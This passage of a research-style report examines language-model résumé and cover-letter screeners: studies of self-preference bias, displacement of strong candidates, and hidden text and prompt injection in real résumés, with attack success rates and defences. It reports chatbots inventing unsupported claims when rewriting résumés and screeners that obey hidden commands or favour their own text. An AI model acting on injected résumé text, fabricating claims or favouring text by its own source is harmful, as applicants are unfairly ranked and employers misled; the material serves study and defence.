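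Other screeners did favour their own letters, though less than the published figures suggest. With the CV visible, the gap for a screener's own letters was +0.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, +0.19 for GPT-5-mini and +0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But letters by these three models also had the largest average gaps across the whole panel. Subtracting each writer's average gap leaves about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points of self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference even before that correction.

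### How many strong candidates lose their place?

A tenth of a point matters only if it changes who is shortlisted. Pagan and colleagues estimated this by testing for *displacement*, in which a stronger candidate loses a shortlist place to a weaker one because of the models the two used to write their applications.

For each screener and job, the researchers ranked the fifty candidates by that screener's CV-only scores and treated the top 25 as the correct shortlist. They then gave the top 25 letters written by one model and the bottom 25 letters written by another, and had the screener score the CVs and letters together, with ties going to the stronger candidate. Each candidate who moved from the bottom 25 into the top 25 displaced someone on the shortlist.

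Some displacement happens even when everyone uses the same writer model, because scores vary between runs and a letter can change the screener's view of a candidate. This baseline was between 7.6% and 9.5% of the top 25, depending on the model, and averaged 8.2%, or about two people. The effect of the writer models is whatever comes on top:

net displacement = displacement with different writer models − displacement when everyone uses the stronger group's model

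In the worst pairing, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the strong candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the weaker candidates' letters. Net displacement was 7.3 percentage points, or about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates. In total, roughly four strong candidates lost their places, but about two of them would have lost them anyway. The effect was larger with GPT-4o-mini as the screener, where the worst pairings reached 12.8 points, or 3.2 people.

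An employer will probably lose fewer than two strong candidates in every 25 this way. That figure comes from the worst of 110 possible pairings, and it assumes that every strong candidate uses the least favoured model while every weaker candidate uses one of the most favoured. In a real pool, some strong candidates would use the more favoured model and some weaker ones the less favoured one, so many of the effects would cancel out in the total, though not for the individuals concerned. Pairings of two hosted models probably displace fewer people, since the hosted models' win rates are closer together.

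Pagan and colleagues describe their estimates as almost certainly lower bounds, because applicants who use no AI may fare even worse. They may be right about those applicants, but the experiment didn't include any. If every applicant uses one of the eleven models, the estimate for the worst pairing is closer to an upper limit.

The shortlist was also unusually long. It included half the candidates, whereas an employer with 250 applications might interview ten. The people who swapped places were probably near the middle of the ranking, where the 24th and 27th candidates may be hard to tell apart. If so, the swap makes little difference to the employer, but the candidate who drops out loses the chance of an interview.

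### Were the strong candidates really strong?

None of the candidates had applied for the jobs they were matched with. Pagan and colleagues matched CVs to advertisements by text similarity, which can reward shared vocabulary and miss relevant experience described in other words. No human recruiter checked the matches or judged the candidates.

The scores suggest that many of the matches were poor. On the screeners' scale, 4 to 6 means relevant background but too little specific experience, and a strong match starts at 7. The strong group averaged only 4.83 with both documents. GPT-4o-mini was an exception and gave them 7.10.

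This makes the displacement figure harder to apply to real hiring, but it doesn't undermine the preference gap, which compares letters for the same person. People usually apply for jobs they think they could do, so real applicants may be more alike in qualifications than these two groups were. The CV would then separate them less, and the letter could matter more than it did in the experiment. Real applicants can also correct a chatbot's draft and add their own details, which would make letters from different models less distinct.

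### Do applicants who can't pay lose out?

Pagan and colleagues argue that the preference for hosted models harms poorer applicants, because people without paid access have only free, locally run models, whose letters score worst. The claim about scores is well supported, since both local models ranked at the bottom with and without the CV. The claim that people without paid access have only local models is much weaker.

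The two local models were also the smallest, at about 8 billion parameters each. Pagan and colleagues chose small models because larger ones won't run on ordinary computers, and they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of size from the effect of running locally. A screener receives only the text, with no information about where the model ran, so size is the more likely reason these models' letters scored worse.

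Most people who can't pay for a chatbot can use a hosted one for free. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, free users have access to GPT-5.6 Luna and can send unlimited everyday text messages. Google offers its Flash-Lite model free in the Gemini app. Someone who can't spare $20 a month seems more likely to use one of these on a phone than to install a language model on a laptop, which takes some technical skill and a fairly powerful machine. The experiment collected no data on who uses which model.

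Free and paying users still don't get the same models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Luna as the default for free users and the more capable Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected that free users no longer have access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, though OpenAI replied that Luna is better than the free model it replaced. Google lists its Flash and Pro models under a $19.99-a-month plan, and the writer with the highest gap in the letter-only test was a Flash model.

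But a more expensive model didn't reliably produce a better-scoring letter. The top three writers in both letter conditions were all lightweight models, which developers sell as cheaper alternatives to their flagships. The experiment's two flagships, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked lower. If that pattern holds for current models, an applicant who uses a free chatbot may be at little or no disadvantage against one who pays. Luna, Sol and Flash-Lite were not among the eleven writers, and directly comparing letters from a company's free and paid models would be a much better test.

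## Is the preference a bias or a judgement of better writing?

A screener that picks a chatbot's summary over the candidate's own may be choosing the better summary. Its preference is legitimate if the chatbot's summary is better, and illegitimate otherwise. Counting how often each summary wins can't show which is the case, because several explanations predict the same winner. A test also has to check other predictions, on which those explanations differ.

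| Explanation | What a test should find |
|---|---|
| The screener recognises its own text | It favours its own text over all other text, and the better it recognises its own text, the more it favours it |
| It favours predictable text | It favours whatever is easy for it to predict, whoever wrote it |
| It rewards style and tailoring | Measurable features of the text account for its choices |
| The machine's text is better | People who don't know the authors agree with it |
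| The screener is unsure and makes mistakes | It makes as many mistakes in favour of other models' text as in favour of its own |

More than one of these can be true of the same screener.

### Does a screener recognise its own text?

The idea that self-recognition drives self-preference comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. They then showed each model one of its own summaries alongside one from another source and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

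To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

Panickssery and colleagues also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these fell on the same line. They take this as evidence that the training itself didn't distort the result. But it could also mean that something else affects both measures. Both are based on how confident the model is in its choice, and training made the models more confident in general. The researchers accept that their experiments support a causal link but don't prove it.

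When given one summary at a time, as a screener that scores applications is, only GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from others' with any real accuracy. GPT-3.5 still showed signs of favouring its own, which suggests that recognition doesn't fully explain the preference.

Recognition also doesn't easily explain why screeners favour other models' text over human text, a preference that made up most of the effect in Żatuchin's re-analysis. It could if a screener mistook other models' text for its own. Llama 2 showed a similar confusion: it could tell its own summaries from human ones, but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

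Xu and colleagues consider self-recognition a plausible cause of the preference in their résumé experiment. As a remedy, they told screeners not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text, and the preference shrank. However, the same instruction also told screeners to focus only on the quality of the content, so either part could have reduced the preference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that removes differences in wording. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections without knowing which model had made each one. The selections had no prose style to recognise, but the choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify the model 50.7% of the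 time, compared with 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections of story ingredients higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. Among the eight judges that used the scale properly, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Choosing story ingredients differs greatly from writing a résumé, but the result suggests that any self-preference depends on wording.

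### What happens when the screener is told who wrote the text?

Chae and colleagues then added labels to selections that a judge had scored about equally. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for those labelled as the work of "another language model". Who had actually made the selection had almost no effect on the score. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

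The résumé and cover letter experiments used no such labels, so labels can't have caused their results directly. But labels help to test the recognition explanation, because they can show whether identifying an application as machine-written raises its score.

The answer depends on the model. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to score the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, which was neutral, contained a person's name or named a chatbot. Each model scored each combination of text and filename 152 times. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol scored the texts 0.09 points lower under the chatbot names than under the neutral name and "Sergey", and Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 higher.

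The models didn't consistently favour their own brand on these human-written texts, but the effects on individual texts could be much larger than the averages. When the filename credited Claude rather than a rival, Sonnet gave an exam answer 0.75 points more and a book extract 0.56 points less. With only four texts, it is hard to say what caused the difference. In a second experiment with 90 machine-written texts, Popov did find some preference for a model's own writing.

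Literary judgements show a similar effect. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), the share of choices that went to AI-written passages rose to 61.5% when those passages were labelled as human-written. Identifying a text as machine-written would therefore lower the score many models give it. So the preference for AI-written text over human-written text is unlikely to come mainly from screeners detecting and rewarding machine authorship. They more likely respond to properties of the text without identifying its source.

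### Does it favour text that it finds predictable?

One such property is *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a particular model. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which can be part of a word). If the n words that actually follow have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the words "proven", "track" and "record" probabilities of 1/16, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if each word were one of four equally likely options. If the words in "ran monthly wages" have probabilities of 1/16, 1/32 and 1/8, the product is 1/4,096 and the perplexity is 16. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it generates text by selecting words to which it gives high probability.

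Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges reward this familiarity. They used pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues use this difference of 52 points as their measure of self-preference, and Xu and colleagues construct their adjusted difference the same way.

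They then looked at perplexity in six open models. Most of these judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers.

That would make self-preference a side effect of preferring familiar text. It could also explain AI-over-human preference, if models trained on similar material can easily predict each other's prose. But Wataoka and colleagues left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because they couldn't obtain its perplexity values. They later found the same pattern in several Llama models. The evidence is also correlational, and predictable text may be better in ways the human votes don't fully capture.

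Neither Xu and colleagues nor Pagan and colleagues measured perplexity, so its role in hiring is untested. If screeners do reward predictable text, they could favor bland prose and, worse, penalize applicants for listing an unusual employer or a rare skill. Such details are hard to predict, but they may be the most informative part of a résumé.

### Can a model be right to prefer itself?

Maths problems have correct answers, so they can be used to check whether a model is right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths, general knowledge and programming. Models that were better at solving the problems preferred their own answers more often, and they were mostly right to do so. When only one of two maths answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose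 its own, that choice was right 96.6% of the time.

Yet when Qwen's own maths answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Most of its votes for itself can still be correct, because it was seldom wrong. Suppose that in 100 pairs with one correct answer each, Qwen's answer is the correct one in 96, and it votes for itself in all of those. In the other four it votes for itself 86% of the time, or about 3.4 times. Then 96 of its 99.4 votes for itself are correct, or 96.6%.

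So a strong model can have mostly legitimate preferences and still be a poor judge of its own mistakes. In screening, those rare mistakes could matter a lot, because they would include cases where a candidate wrote something better than the model would have.

But the 86% doesn't necessarily show favouritism. A model that gets a problem wrong may not understand it well enough to judge anyone's answer.

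### How much self-preference is just error?

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate favouritism from error by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from a different model. The question should be just as hard for the judge, but it no longer has an answer of its own to favour.

Let J be the judge, R a model with a better answer to question x, and K another model whose answer is also worse than R's. Write s(J over R) for the probability that the judge votes for its own answer against R's, and s(K over R) for the probability that it votes for K's answer against R's. For each question, the excess self-preference is

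Δ(x) = s(J over R) − s(K over R)

The judge's score is the average of Δ over all such questions. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 34% of the time, and only the difference of 20 points counts as self-preference. These figures come from just 20 questions.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess self-preference |
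|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65% | 23 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54% | 20 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Maths | 33% | −5 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49% | −18 |

In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own. But GPT-5 determined which summaries were inferior, so the result depends on another model's judgement.

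The main figure from this work, 89.6%, is easy to misread in the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. According to the introduction, evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of self-preference on average, and the conclusion says that only 10.4% exceeds the baseline. But the abstract says that about half of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if most self-preference survives the test.

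The detailed results support the introduction. Across the 50 combinations of model and dataset they list, excluding the news summaries, measured self-preference falls by an average of 89.6%. Some reductions are larger than 100% because the judge favoured other models' inferior answers over its own. Counting those as 100% would lower the average to about 85%. Either way, most of the measured self-preference disappears, though larger models such as Llama 3.3-70B still show a substantial amount on some tasks.

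Roytburg and colleagues tested maths, code, general knowledge, reading comprehension, translation, summaries and similar tasks, but no résumés. Their method also doesn't test whether models prefer AI writing to human writing, because language models wrote both of the inferior answers. Xu and colleagues' screeners picked their own summaries even where people preferred the candidate's, but the experiment lacked a comparison like Roytburg and colleagues', so it didn't show how often the screeners would have picked another model's equally weak summary instead.

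Uncertainty alone is still a poor explanation for the preference over human text. A judge that guessed would pick its own text about half the time, but the larger models in the résumé experiment picked theirs far more often. An unsure judge would be wrong this consistently only if it relied on some cue that favours machine text.

### Which features of the text do screeners reward?

The cue with the most evidence in hiring is tailoring, meaning how closely the application's text fits the job advertisement. Pagan and colleagues measured 20 features of their machine-written cover letters, including length, readability, emotional tone and similarity in meaning to the advertisement, and estimated how each related to the screeners' scores.

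When the screeners saw only the letter, its similarity to the advertisement had the strongest link to the score. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity went with about 0.83 more points on the ten-point scale. The next strongest link was with reading ease, at about 0.30 points. All nine screeners gave higher scores to letters that were more similar to the advertisement.

Some of the preference for letters that resemble the advertisement is probably a legitimate response to the candidate. A suitable candidate has relevant experience, so an accurate letter about that experience will resemble the advertisement. The regression doesn't distinguish such a letter from one that merely repeats the employer's words. When the screeners also had the CV, they rewarded similarity to the CV as much as similarity to the advertisement (0.60 each), which suggests they were partly checking the letter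 against the candidate's record.

The results also show that a model doesn't simply favour letters written the way it writes. GPT-4o-mini wrote the letters closest to the advertisements, but when it screened letters alone, it rewarded closeness less than any other model did, so this closeness helped its letters more with the other screeners.

Pagan and colleagues also asked whether the writer model matters beyond the text features they measured. They compared statistical models by R², the share of the variation in scores that each explains. When the screeners saw both documents, a statistical model using the job, the screener and the candidate's CV-only score had an R² of 0.906. Adding the writer model's identity raised it to 0.911, and adding the text features instead raised it to 0.910. The features therefore explain almost as much additional variation as the writer's identity does, though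 both add little.

With the letter alone, R² was 0.669. Adding writer identity raised it to 0.695, and adding text features instead raised it to 0.706. Pagan and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of a hidden "writer fingerprint". This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't quite establish it, because writer identity and text features could explain similar amounts of variation but different parts of it. A stricter test would add writer identity to a model that already contained the text features and check whether the fit improved.

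These results explain why screeners prefer one machine-written letter to another, but they can't show why screeners prefer machine text to human text, because the experiment included no human letters. Tailoring to a job advertisement can't explain the preference in Xu and colleagues' experiment, because neither the writer models nor the screeners had an advertisement. General style, predictability and better writing remain possible explanations there.

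### When are two résumés equally good?

Whether the preference is a bias depends on what the screener is supposed to judge. Xu and colleagues define quality as how effectively a résumé communicates a given set of information about a candidate, including its clarity, coherence, fluency and organisation. Their human judges rated summaries on similar qualities before choosing the better one.

The regression can only approximate this, because it doesn't directly measure whether a sentence is clear or whether the summary leads with the right experience. If the machine's summaries were better in ways the regression doesn't measure, it would count the difference as self-preference. The adjusted figures therefore rule out only some explanations based on quality.

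An employer usually wants to know which candidate would do the job better. By that standard, two accurate résumés with the same facts about the same person are equally good, even if the prose differs. Clear writing is still a legitimate consideration because it helps a screener find the relevant facts. If a payroll clerk's experience is buried in a confusing paragraph, a screener may reasonably miss it. But if both versions make it equally clear that the candidate has run a payroll for 80 staff, a higher score for the more polished one is not evidence of greater skill at payroll.

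For jobs that involve writing, such as press officer or technical writer, it is legitimate to reward good prose if the application is evidence of how the applicant would write at work. A letter that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request is weak evidence of how well the applicant writes unaided. A chatbot-written letter may be better evidence of how they would write in the job if they would use the same tools there and they chose, checked and edited the text.

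The screener also has to prefer the same prose as the intended readers. In Laurito and colleagues' product test, language models mostly chose the machine-written advertisements, while people mostly chose the human-written ones. A company that used such a model to hire copywriters could be rewarding the style its customers like less.

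## How do applicants try to manipulate automated screening?

Most of what applicants do to get past a screener is ordinary editing that careers advisers recommend. Some applications contain invented experience, and about one résumé in a hundred contains text that software can read but people can't see. Hidden text is a common form of *prompt injection*, the placing of text in a document to influence a model that reads it. It often works in laboratory tests, but there is no good evidence on how often it gets real applicants shortlisted.

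### From editing to invention

Correcting grammar or reordering a résumé doesn't deceive anyone, though Chen and Xiao found that it can change the result. Tailoring a résumé to the job is also widely accepted. Dartmouth's careers advice page *The new arms race* (2025) recommends matching the advertisement's wording and warns that a repeated keyword carries less weight than a sentence about work the applicant has done.

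Mass applications are harder to judge, because each one may be honest even when there are too many for recruiters to handle. Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) surveyed job seekers, recruiters and hiring managers in four countries. In the US, 49% of job seekers were sending more applications than a year earlier, and 34% of recruiters spent up to half their week filtering out spam and junk. An applicant could also try to choose a chatbot that matches the employer's screener, though this helps little once the screener has the CV.

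Applicants who knowingly submit invented experience are being deceptive, but chatbots also invent experience without being asked. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve ten synthetic résumés for two job advertisements each, three times per advertisement. Of the 60 results, 58 contained at least one claim that the original résumé didn't support, and the average was 6.8 such claims per résumé. Strict instructions not to add anything lowered the average to 0.92, but half of the résumés still contained at least one unsupported claim. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, added unsupported claims to 18 of 20 résumés without those instructions.

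Many of these claims were small exaggerations, such as dropping the word "basic" before a skill, but others were more serious. Each advertisement included a requirement that the candidate didn't meet, and in one set of runs without the strict instructions, the model said the candidate met it about 47% of the time. Takano checked 60 outputs by hand against a list of true facts and still found an unsupported claim in 75% of them. An applicant who skims a chatbot's draft could easily submit something false without meaning to. Ten synthetic résumés and one reviewer are too few to show how often this happens in real applications.

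### What counts as cheating?

Employers and applicants disagree even about using a chatbot to write an application. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a survey of 600 US hiring managers in which nearly 20% said they would reject a candidate for an AI-generated résumé or cover letter, and 14.5% wanted no AI at any stage of the application. Applicants often can't tell which employers these are. The Independent quotes an industry view that very few companies have policies on AI in recruiting.

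People disagree more sharply about hidden text. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a London consultant who added hidden praise to his résumé. He said that agencies use AI to screen CVs and argued, "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." A recruiter in North Carolina finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicants who used it. A British recruiter said that some managers see the trick as a stroke of genius and others as deceit.

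Applicants have the strongest case for hiding words in an application when a crude filter would reject a qualified person for not using a particular term. Hidden words that name skills the person really has don't misstate their abilities. However, shortlist places are limited, so when the trick works, it mainly hurts other applicants, who had no more say in the employer's choice of software. Hiding the text also prevents a recruiter from questioning it, and an applicant who has the skill can list it openly.

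### Hidden text in 196,682 real résumés

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common hidden text is in résumés. They examined two collections of anonymised résumés from hireEZ. One had 83,277 résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The other had 113,405 from several employers' applicant tracking systems, dated July 2019 to December 2025.

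They built two detectors that look for differences between what a person sees and what software extracts. The first uses simple rules to find text that would be practically invisible on the page, for example because it is tiny or nearly the same colour as the background. A language model then reads only the suspicious passages and decides whether each is a deliberate trick or a formatting accident. The second detector gives a picture of each page and the extracted text to a model that can process images, and asks it what appears in the text but not in the picture.

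The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand.

| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector did | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image-based detector did | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither did | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, they estimated that 86.1% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7% of the image-based detector's. They still used the rule-based detector for the full count because it took 1.35 seconds per résumé instead of 25 and cost less than a hundredth as much.

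The detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the matching product and 0.91% in the tracking systems. Zhang and colleagues call these rates a conservative lower bound because the detector must miss some cases. That is a little too confident, since about one flag in seven is wrong, and removing those would lower the overall rate to about 0.9%. The true rate could also be several times higher, because finding no manipulation in 100 unflagged résumés is compatible with the detector missing it in up to about 3% of all unflagged résumés. About 1% is a reasonable central estimate, but the hand checks don't establish it precisely.

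Of the flagged résumés, 90.5% in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems contained hidden content but no commands. The hidden content was most often a list of skills, but it also included invented experience, qualifications and text copied from the job advertisement. Roughly 140 résumés, or about one in 1,400, contained commands addressed to the model. So most of what these researchers count as prompt injection is an old trick for beating keyword filters, and they found it in résumés from 2019, before LLM screening was common.

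The rate in the tracking systems stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5% to 1.0% over 17 months. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of being caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation.

In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article, Kingery (2026) nonetheless describes the trend as accelerating and says the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This must refer to the estimated number of résumés with hidden text, not their share. If the share fell by a third while the number rose sevenfold, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. HireEZ has many more résumés to check, but its applicants have not become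 more likely to hide text.

### Why do other counts differ so much?

In the Greenhouse survey, 41% of 1,200 US job seekers said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters, and 52% of the rest were considering it. Yet Greenhouse estimated that only 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star.

The survey counts people who have ever tried the trick, whereas the scan counts documents, so both figures can be right, but only if most of those people used it on a small fraction of their applications. Some respondents may instead have thought the question included ordinary keywords. The 1% figure is the better guide to what a screener receives, because it agrees with Zhang and colleagues' count from a different company.

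ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. The Independent reports that this figure applies only to the company's new AI system, and that the share of all the company's résumés is probably in single digits. One of the hireEZ researchers told Kingery that some applicants may have included hidden text by accident, by using templates they didn't know contained it.

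### Does it get anyone shortlisted?

Zhang and colleagues can't say how often these tricks succeed, because their data didn't include hiring decisions and they chose not to test the tricks on working systems.

Three news reports give conflicting accounts of whether hidden prompts work, and none includes a controlled comparison. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé and six from about 30 with hidden prompts. She sent the two sets at different times and perhaps to different kinds of employer, and people whose tricks failed have less reason to talk to a reporter. Recruiters interviewed for Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say hidden prompts don't influence hiring software. Fortune (2024) reported a ManpowerGroup executive's guess that hidden keywords might account for 10% or 15%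 of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés.

In a laboratory test reported in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They added one sentence to a single résumé, either general praise or a direct instruction to the model, and counted how often that candidate moved up. In one version all ten candidates had five years' experience, and in another, five of them had ten years'.

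| Screener | Candidate with the added text | Moved up with praise | Moved up with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One of ten equals | 86% (average gain 4.2 places) | 85% (4.1) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Less experienced, in a mixed pool | 41% (3.0) | 93% (6.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | One of ten equals | 7% (0.6) | 60% (2.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Less experienced, in a mixed pool | 7% (0.0) | 46% (2.6) |

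Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, which understates the result for DeepSeek. A candidate who gains 6.5 places in a list of ten must finish at 3.5 or better on average, ahead of at least half of the five stronger candidates. The advantage disappears as more candidates use the trick. With DeepSeek and equal candidates, it was close to zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained the text. At the 1% rate found in real résumés, almost nobody using the trick would face a rival who also used it.

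The résumés came from one template and differed only in experience, so the model had little else to go on. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic material, 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. Each screener rated a candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if the rating rose. Hidden keywords succeeded 7% to 23% of the time with most models, and hidden commands 8% to 39%. The most effective attack, text that misrepresented the job's requirements, succeeded 33% to 98% of the time. Some of the rises at the low end may just be variation between runs.

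GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were the exceptions, since every kind of attack succeeded against them more than 80% of the time when reasoning was set to the minimum. The success rate against GPT-5 mini fell from about 95% to about 20% when it reasoned at length, so an employer who turns reasoning down to save money may make the screener much easier to fool.

Ratings also vary between people, so a higher rating isn't always wrong. Mu and colleagues therefore looked at 19 pairs where all three human judges had rejected the candidate. The models rated 5% of these as potential or strong matches without an attack and 42% with one.

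Hidden keywords are by far the most common trick in real résumés, but they were usually the least effective in these tests. Zhang and colleagues suspect the opposite is true in practice, because many hiring systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before matching keywords, so a command may never reach the model. Both could be right, since Mu and colleagues' screeners read the profiles directly.

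### Which defences work?

An employer can detect hidden text by comparing the page as displayed with the extracted text, as hireEZ now does with both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors. General-purpose detectors of prompt injection are a poor substitute because they mostly search for commands. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text, one general-purpose detector found 5 of the 100 and another found 7. A third found 87 but flagged almost every résumé.

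A simpler measure is to remove hidden text and give the screener only what a person would see. This works on hidden keywords as well as hidden commands, and it doesn't require judging whether the applicant meant to cheat. It doesn't address lies in the visible text.

The other main defence is to keep applicants' text separate from instructions. If a system adds the résumé straight after the employer's instructions, the model has no clear sign of where one ends and the other begins. A better system marks where the résumé starts and ends, prevents the applicant's text from imitating those marks, and tells the model to treat everything between them as evidence, never as an instruction.

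*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared removal and separation on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained an attack. Filters that removed hidden text and suspicious wording let 16.7% of attacks through. Separation, which marks off the document's text, stopped every attack on its own. But Barach had written the screener, a simple program, to ignore any command inside the marked area, so separation couldn't fail.

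*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 constructed résumés. Separating the résumé from the instructions and stating who could change the rules cut compliance with requests embedded in the résumés from about 96% to below 6%, though the benefit varied between models. An attack could also distort a model's stated reasons without changing its decision, which matters if a recruiter relies on the model's summary.

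Separating the model's instructions from the application text doesn't address most of what applicants hide. A hidden list of false skills contains no command, so the model will consider it as evidence even if it follows its instructions perfectly. Employers therefore also need to remove hidden text.

Telling the screener to punish cheats is a much worse defence. Mu and colleagues combined such an instruction with extra training to recognise foreign commands. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 42% to 16%, but the share of honest candidates who passed fell from 46.2% to 26.8%. If 1% of 10,000 applicants hid text, this defence would stop about 26 successful attacks and reject about 1,900 honest applicants who would otherwise have passed.

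Detectors also flag honest applicants. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy estimate implies that about 280 of their 2,030 flagged résumés contained no deliberate trick. The false alarms they examined typically came from decorative text or leftovers from templates and file conversion. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person with the evidence attached. According to The Star, however, some recruiters automatically reject flagged applicants, and someone rejected because of a template would probably never learn why.

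## What can an employer still learn from a written application?

An employer can learn facts from an application, such as a licence or a previous job, and can also draw conclusions from the effort that went into writing it. Chatbots have made those conclusions much less reliable. On the freelancing website where economists have studied this most closely, a letter tailored to the job now improves an applicant's chances much less than it did before ChatGPT. It is less clear whether employers have ended up hiring worse workers.

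### Why a costly letter is informative

In economics, a *signal* is something an applicant does that informs an employer because able applicants can do it more easily than others. Michael Spence set out this theory in 1973 and applied it to education, but it also applies to cover letters.

Suppose an employer notices only applicants who send a letter tailored to the job, and any applicant would put in up to 10 units of time and effort to be noticed. An able applicant already understands the work and needs 5 units to write such a letter. A weaker applicant has to find out what the job involves, so needs 15. The able applicant therefore writes a tailored letter, and the weaker applicant sends a generic one. The employer can then safely assume that anyone who sends a tailored letter is able, even if nothing in the letter is useful in itself.

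A chatbot now cuts the effort of writing a tailored letter to 0.1 for both able and less able applicants. Each gains a net 9.9 by sending one, so everyone does. If 30% of applicants are able, the chance that the writer of a tailored letter is able falls from 100% to 30%, which is what the employer would have estimated without reading it. Applicants still can't safely send a generic letter, because an employer may take it as a lack of interest.

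The signal can fail long before writing becomes free. In this example it works only while

cost to able applicants < value of being noticed < cost to weaker applicants

If the weaker applicant's cost falls from 15 to 9, both will write tailored letters. The letter also can't separate applicants if it costs them all the same. If it cost everyone 5, for example, everyone would write one. The economist Bo Cowgill stresses that the costs must differ between applicants in an interview for Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* Benzell gives the example of a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion, a test that becomes too easy once the tribe gets guns.

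### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for such a signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them. Each bid consists of a price and a short written proposal, similar to a cover letter. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They include applications from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

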